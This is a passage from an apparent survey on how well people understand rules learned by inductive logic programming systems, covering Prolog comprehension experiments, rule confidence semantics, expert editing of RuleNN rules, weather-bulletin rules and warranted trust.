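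In the experiment, 78 students with some knowledge of Prolog answered seven questions about each of four family relations. Half of the programs used an invented predicate. Some students saw the names father and mother, and others saw q1 and q2. Meaningful names helped, but invented predicates did not help in general. They came closest to helping with the great-grandparent relation when the names were meaningless. In that case, students who answered the questions before trying to name the relation scored about 1.6 points higher with the program that used the invented predicate, which was shorter (p = 0.09).

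The table covers the three relations for which the long and short programs are equivalent. The last two columns give average scores out of 7 for students who named the relation correctly and for those who gave a wrong name.

| Relation | Symbols, without and with p1 | Students who named it correctly | Score, correct name | Score, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 36, 21 | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
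| Great-grandparent | 96, 24 | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30, 27 | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation answered more questions correctly, although working through the questions may also have helped them to recognise it. Ancestor was the hardest of the three despite its short programs, so a count of symbols is only a rough guide to difficulty. Its recursive definition probably made it hard, though tiredness may have contributed because every student saw it last.

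Names from real data can be as obscure as invented ones. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li cite the Freebase predicate /american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team, which few readers could interpret without knowing how Freebase builds its names.

Differentiable learners often attach a confidence or weight to each rule, and the meaning of that number depends on the system. Suppose two rules support the same conclusion and each has the number 0.4. In an NTP, a proof through either rule can score at most 0.4. In Neural LP, the weights add up to 0.8. If the numbers are independent probabilities, the conclusion has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The conclusion would therefore meet a threshold of 0.5 in the last two cases, but in an NTP it would need another proof. A reader who sees only the rules and their numbers can't tell which calculation applies.

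Near-duplicate rules cause a related problem. An NTP may start with 20 copies of a template, and several copies can decode to the same rule with different confidences. Others differ by one condition. If a list contains both "a sentence that mentions a notice is about communication" and the same rule restricted to the future tense, the second rule adds nothing under ordinary logic, but in a system that adds up weights it still raises some scores, so a reader can't cross it out.

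The layout of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered faster and more accurately with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, people understood independent if-then rules better than ordered lists, where a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. They were three times as accurate with the independent rules when describing a class in writing.

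### Experts who edited learned rules

In 2020, Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues had experts revise the rules learned by RuleNN, a differentiable rule learner (*Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*). RuleNN classifies sentences by their verbs and the words connected with them, and uses softmax weights to choose the conditions of each rule. It produced 188 rules for sentences about communication in legal contracts.

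Four data scientists who knew logic and language processing each spent half an hour with these rules. They could add or remove conditions and see how well a rule did on the training data. Each kept about six to eight rules. One rule originally required a future-tense verb and the word "notice" or "communication". The participants knew that contracts can also describe communication in the present tense, so they removed the tense condition. This raised the rule's recall (the share of communication sentences it found) by 5%, while its precision stayed at about 75%.

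Sen and colleagues then combined the choices of three participants at a time, which gave four rule sets. Three of these had F1 scores about 25% higher than a bidirectional LSTM's. The comparison left out the 188 unedited rules, so it doesn't show how much editing helped. RuleNN already outperformed the LSTM on these sentences before any editing, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.788 against 0.653. The four sets also overlap heavily, since any two share two participants.

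The study does show that experts can quickly reduce a long list to a short one that still performs well. Their knowledge may have been especially useful here because IBM was a party to every training contract, while the test contracts came from a wider range of companies.

### Rules for weather bulletins

Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, used the discrete learner FastLAS2 to explain the symbols on the forecast maps of a regional weather service in north-eastern Italy. Forecasters at the service helped to select 70 days of data and advised on what to include, such as large weather fronts and the hours of sunlight in each season. Two of the learned rules are, in words:

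- In summer, the forecast for Trieste is "mostly clear" if there are fewer than three hours of cloud, humidity falls in the afternoon and the morning wind is from the east.
- In winter, the forecast for Gorizia is light rain if there are fewer than three hours of cloud, humidity falls there in the afternoon and humidity rises in Trieste.

The first rule sounds plausible. The second is just as readable, but it oddly links little cloud and falling humidity with rain. This might reflect a real local pattern or a coincidence in the 70 days. The learned rules were about 84% accurate on the training data and 57% on days the system had not seen, so some of them probably fit coincidences.

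Forecasters are well placed to judge such rules, but Santi and colleagues report no test in which forecasters or members of the public read them. Dreossi describes plans for a similar tool for judges and lawyers. The tool would learn from Italian court decisions on questions such as whether a street theft counts as robbery.

### Trust and warranted trust

People trust a model if they accept its predictions, and their trust is warranted if they accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. Without seeing the rules, users accept 60 of the right predictions and 10 of the wrong ones. With the rules, they accept 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. They now accept 94 predictions instead of 70, and judge 78 correctly instead of 70. But they catch only 2 of the 20 errors instead of 10, which would be a worse result if errors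 were dangerous.

A 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, summarised by Muggleton and colleagues, found that people understood a system better and trusted it more when it explained why it acted as it did. Greater trust does not show that people would notice a mistake. In their paper on the island game, Ai and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may rely too much on explanations even when the system is wrong.

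The experiments on learning from rules can't settle this question, because the chemistry and game rules were correct and participants only had to learn and apply them. The data scientists who worked with RuleNN discarded most of its rules, but some of those may have been redundant rather than wrong. The data scientists could also check each rule's results on the training data, so they did not have to find errors by reading alone.

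Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the rule, such as the one implying that Germany borders Europe. Others, like the error in the Gorizia rule, take expert knowledge or more data to spot. An NTP can also go wrong when its rules are correct. One derived that Abe is Milhouse's grandparent by matching Milhouse with Lisa. To catch that mistake, a person would need to see the highest-scoring proof, including which names it matched and how closely, as well as the grandparent rule.
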